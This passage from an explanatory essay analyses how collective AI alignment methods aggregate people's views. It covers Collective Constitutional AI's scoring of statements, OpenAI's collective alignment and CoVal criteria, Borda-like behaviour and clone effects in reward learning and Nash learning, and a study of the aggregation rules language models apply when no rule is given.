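To choose among these statements, software first sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. A statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. For example, if 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other agreed, the score was 0.72. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, which required much more agreement than a majority, though *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule.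 A statement accepted by all of one group and 70 per cent of the other would have failed.

Apart from the sorting into groups, this is question-by-question voting, and nobody checked the chosen statements for conflicts. The high cut-off gives some protection, because an original calculation shows that a contradictory set would need at least seven statements. If the shares of the two groups that agree with a statement multiply to at least 0.723, the shares that do not agree add up to at most 30 percentage points. No consistent person agrees with every statement in a contradictory set, so across the whole set the shares that do not agree must add up to at least 100 points in each group, or 200 in total, and six statements can contribute at most 180.

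The calculation assumes the shares are accurate for the whole panel, but each participant voted on only about one statement in seven. If the software had shown statements at random, only about 19 people would have voted on both statements in any given pair. The data therefore contain little information about how many people accept both of two linked statements.

The researchers also merged similar statements so that a popular idea would not gain weight by appearing several times, but some mergers joined two demands with "and". For example, they combined a statement that the AI should be easily understandable with one that its answers should be clear and concise. If 86 per cent of each group accept each half, each half scores 0.74 and passes. However, as few as 72 per cent of each group may accept both halves, in which case the merged statement would score 0.52.

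Logical contradiction is probably not the main danger, however, because most of the principles are instructions to maximise or minimise some quality. One is to choose the response that is most helpful to the user, and another is to choose the response that least encourages people to hurt themselves or others. These are compatible, but they can favour different responses to a request about locks. Huang and colleagues say that they included each principle independently and left the trade-offs to the model, so in effect the public voted on the premises and the model supplied the linking rule.

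To test the result, the researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one with the public constitution and one with Anthropic's. They scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3 per cent for the public constitution and 72.4 for Anthropic's) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2). The model with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. People who chatted with both models found them about equally helpful. The model with Anthropic's constitution scored slightly better on harmlessness, though the difference was barely significant.

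None of these tests measured whether the models followed their principles, so the tests cannot show how the models settled conflicts. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write constitutions, notes that researchers had not yet studied how closely models trained on constitutions follow any specific principle.

### Inferring principles from verdicts

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) started from verdicts instead. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English and a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 requests on subjects where values differ. They ranked four responses to each request and explained their choices. A language model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political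 content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a researcher drafted changes after reading the responses, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. In the other, a model drafted changes and kept those that brought the rankings based on the Spec closer to the participants' rankings. The second method resembles a whole-set rule because the test for each change is how well the whole Spec then fits participants' answers. But this test measures disagreement about responses, not principles, so two versions of the Spec that lead to the same rankings for different reasons would score equally well.

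OpenAI's staff then decided which changes to adopt. They also considered risks that no single conversation reveals, such as mass manipulation. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. It acknowledges that participants judged behaviours in isolation, without weighing one principle against another, and that its methods do not yet capture how principles interact.

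The same participants had also rated possible criteria for a good response, and OpenAI released those ratings in January 2026. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) explain in *CoVal* that people saw six criteria for each request and rated each from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own. After cleaning, the data covered 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria.

The full version keeps every usable criterion, including those that conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the response leaves out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is that it includes the Islamic context. A response's score is the sum of the average ratings of the criteria it meets, each multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 5, it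 adds 10 to the score, the same as a criterion that one person wrote and rated 10. Near-duplicates each add to the score. For a question about universal basic income, at least four criteria are differently worded requirements for evidence from places that have tried it.

The shorter version deals with both problems. A language model, with human review, merges criteria that repeat one another and then selects up to four compatible criteria with the highest average ratings. This is close to the ranked-agenda rule. The shorter version is the only one of these exercises with a systematic check for conflicts, but the check covers one request at a time, so the criteria for a request about locks could still conflict with those for a request about alarms.

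To test whether the scores predict people's preferences, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people, 685 of them from the original study, rank new responses to 140 of the requests. The response with the higher score won a little over 60 per cent of individual comparisons. The full version ordered 75 per cent of pairs the same way as the group's average ranking, and the short version 76 per cent, so removing the conflicting criteria did not reduce accuracy. The test was narrow, though, because the three responses to each request were all versions of one that participants had already ranked highly.

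### Learning from comparisons of responses

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators usually choose the better of two responses. A *reward model* learns to give each response a score that predicts these choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses. This is verdict-based voting on one request at a time, and the group never takes a position on the reasons for its verdicts.

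The standard method assumes that the chance of people preferring response y to response z depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y beats z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

The preferences of people who disagree will rarely fit this formula exactly, so training finds an approximate fit. Halpern and colleagues prove that this fit ranks responses as the Borda count does, if the developer knows every pairwise preference and the model can give each response any score. Training settles when each response's predicted average rate of winning against a randomly drawn candidate equals its actual average rate. The predicted rate rises with the response's score, so responses that actually win more often must end up with higher scores. Ranking responses by their actual average rate is equivalent to ranking them by Borda count. The result therefore favours responses that most people find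 acceptable over those that divide people.

Reward learning therefore shares the Borda count's vulnerability to clones. The twelve rankings of lock policies illustrate this if we treat the four drafts as responses. The table gives each draft's average win rate, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. These figures, and those for the other methods below, are original calculations.

| Response | One wording of the answer | Both wordings | Both wordings, weighted |
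|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, first wording (a1) | 53% | 46% | 49% |
| Answer, second wording (a2) | | 58% | 57% |
| Refuse (b) | 53% | 48% | 53% |
| Ask why (c) | 44% | 48% | 44% |

With one wording, answering and refusing tie. Adding the second wording puts a2 clearly ahead and lowers refusing to the level of asking why, although nobody has changed their mind. In a real system, the number of wordings depends on which responses the developer happened to sample.

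The last column uses a correction by Ariel Procaccia and co-authors, which Halpern and colleagues describe. It weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies nearest to it, so near-duplicates split a weight between them. In the table, each wording of the answer has half the weight of refusing or asking why, which restores the original scores for those two responses.

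The method guarantees that adding a near-duplicate changes the scores very little if people's preferences change only slightly between similar responses. Nine of the twelve people prefer a2 to a1, so that condition fails here, and a2 still finishes first. The developer also has to decide how to measure similarity. Two refusals might count as the same response or different ones, depending on how much weight the measure gives to tone.

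Some developers record only which response the majority preferred, not the size of the majority. Reward learning then ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win, a method called the *Copeland rule*. This does not solve the problem. With one wording of the answer, the three responses form a cycle and win one contest each. Adding a second wording gives a2 and c two wins each, while refusing still has one and drops out of the tie.

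*Nash learning from human feedback* uses no scores. It trains the chatbot against versions of itself, aiming for a mix of responses that people would prefer at least half the time to the output of any rival. For a single request with a fixed list of responses, the ideal result is the maximal lottery. Adding a second wording of the answer to the list does not change the lottery's probability of refusing or its probability of asking why.

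Halpern and colleagues warn that this protection covers only exact clones, and near-duplicates can affect the lottery no matter how similar they are. In practice, developers also penalise a model for moving far from its starting point, so the trained mix will differ from the maximal lottery.

Another argument for Nash learning is that it limits how much satisfaction people could lose. If each annotator makes one comparison, no method can be sure of finding the response with the highest average value to people, because the comparisons don't measure how strongly people feel. Let η measure how reliably people choose the response they value more. When η is large, the best possible average value can be about η/2 times what Nash learning achieves, and no other method has a better worst case. For standard reward learning without the penalty, the worst case is at least about twice as bad. These worst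 cases are little guide to typical losses.

Real reward models are also less flexible than the proof about the Borda count assumes. They calculate every score from the same set of parameters, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Luise Ge and co-authors showing that a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of known features can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the second. This can happen because a unanimous comparison can matter less to the overall fit than many other comparisons, whereas the judges in the negligence case were overruled because of how the panel divided the question.

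Asking each annotator for only one comparison hides information, much as asking each person about only one sub-question does. If half the annotators choose each response, they may all be indifferent or they may be strongly divided. Under some conditions, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to tell these cases apart.

### Principles as voters

Conitzer and colleagues proposed a method between having people vote on principles and having them compare responses. Each person would rank responses and justify the ranking by saying how well each response satisfies every principle on a fixed list. The system would learn to rate responses on each principle separately and to combine the ratings into an overall score. This would treat the principles as voters choosing among responses. CoVal is close to this method, but its participants rated how much each criterion mattered, and its formula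 for combining the ratings was fixed in advance.

In the terms used for the stakeholder panel, this is a premise-based procedure whose linking rule comes from people's overall rankings. It is an attractive way to fill the gap in Collective Constitutional AI, where nobody voted on the trade-offs. But Conitzer and colleagues did not test it, and the theory suggests some difficulties.

If the principles only rank the responses, majority votes between pairs of responses can form a cycle. Helpfulness might rank answering first, then asking why, then refusing. Caution might rank asking why first, then refusing, then answering. Brevity might rank refusing first, then answering, then asking why, because asking prolongs the conversation. Each response then loses to another by two principles to one. A principle that appears twice under different names also gets two votes. Voting rules that are independent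 of clones don't prevent this, because they deal with duplicate options, not duplicate voters.

Numerical ratings avoid cycles, but the result depends on the formula used to combine them. If a good response must satisfy two principles, and the system averages people's ratings for each principle and then multiplies the averages, the result can be higher than anyone's own overall rating, just as averaging made the two investors' project look profitable.

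A weighted sum avoids the problem if everyone uses the same weights. If they don't, averaging the weights and ratings separately can still give the wrong result. For example, it understates the privacy objection when the people who care most about privacy are also those who see an intrusion in the response. A weighted sum also lets a good rating on one principle make up for a bad one on another, so it suits trade-offs better than strict conditions like p and q.

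### What comparisons of single cases miss

All these methods have trouble capturing the views of people who care how the model treats different cases relative to one another. Someone might accept a chatbot that jokes about the leaders of both main parties or about neither, but not one that jokes about only one of them. If an annotator with this view sees a request for a joke about one leader, she can't say whether the joke or the refusal is better without knowing how the model responds to the same request about the other.

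Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, analyse such preferences for a single person with several priorities. In their simplest example, a rule assigns two goods, one at a time, to person a or person b. An egalitarian wants each of them to get one good. She would give the first good to a if b gets the second, and to b if a gets the second. If she is asked only about the first good and gives these two cases equal weight, they cancel out and equality has no effect on her answer. The same happens with the second good.

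Now suppose she gives equality a weight of 0.9 and favouring her family, which includes a, a weight of 0.1. Only the family priority affects her answers, so a learner concludes that a should get both goods. By her own standards, that rule scores 0.1, while giving each person one good scores 0.95. Flanigan and Si prove that even unlimited comparisons cannot reveal the weight of a priority that cancels out in this way.

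Other priorities have a visible effect, but a misleading one. Suppose she thinks a should get 60 per cent of the goods and b 40 per cent, and measures unfairness by adding the squares of the two deviations from these shares.

| Who gets the two goods | Shares of a and b | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Both to a | 100% and 0 | 0.32 |
| One each | 50% and 50% | 0.02 |
| Both to b | 0 and 100% | 0.72 |

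If *b* gets the other good, giving this one to *a* reduces unfairness by 0.70. If *a* gets the other good, giving this one to *b* reduces it by 0.30. Weighing the two possibilities equally, she leans towards *a* for both goods. A learner that treats each case separately then gives everything to *a*, although she wanted a nearly even split.

The assumption that people treat all possibilities evenly may be false. An annotator may have a specific idea of how the chatbot behaves elsewhere, and her answers would then contain some information about equality. But to use that information, the developer would have to know what she assumed, and two annotators with the same values could give opposite answers because they assumed different things.

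Flanigan and Si compare this with elections in which voters lack separable preferences, like the residents who wanted either a pool or a tennis court. They suggest asking people directly about their priorities and interpreting the comparisons in light of the answers. This is an argument for written principles, which can apply to many cases at once. For instance, one principle in the constitution from the public exercise is that responses should give balanced information reflecting all sides of a situation.

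Flanigan and Si also question whether people can always choose. In interviews from an earlier study about who should receive a kidney, 18 of the 20 participants showed signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was hard. A forced choice does not distinguish a slight preference from a painful dilemma. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people report that they were torn or indifferent reduced the number of questions needed to learn their priorities.

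### Rules that models apply unasked

When a developer leaves trade-offs to a model, the outcome depends on how the model resolves them. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) tested a related question by showing three language models two users' ratings of five options and asking each model to recommend one option for both. In 1,200 of the cases, the option with the highest total rating differed from the one with the highest minimum rating, meaning the lower of the two users' ratings. Half of these cases used random ratings and half used people's real ratings of films.

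When the users did not say how to combine their ratings, the models recommended a single option at least 93 per cent of the time, without first asking which rule to use. The table shows how often that option had the highest total. Almost all the other recommendations protected the less satisfied user.

| Model | Random ratings | Film ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 55.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 26.9% |
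| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 60.9% |

When Du told the models which of the two rules to use, they chose the right option in all 1,500 trials. But when he repeated an identical request without naming a rule, the recommendation changed in 8 per cent of cases for GPT, 10 per cent for Qwen and 20 per cent for Claude, so the models do not seem to have a settled rule of their own.

Explicitly letting the models choose did not remove the differences between them. Telling them to leave the trade-off to the users had a much larger effect. The models then made a recommendation in at most one case in a thousand. They nearly always explained which option each approach would favour and asked the users to decide.

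Two people's ratings of five options are much simpler than a constitution with dozens of principles, and none of Du's cases involved linked sub-questions. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a model will fill in a missing linking rule predictably. If the lock company's panel votes only on principles, two models trained on the same list may well handle the disputed requests differently. The company could reduce that risk by also asking the panel about some of those requests and writing the trade-offs it chooses into the policy.
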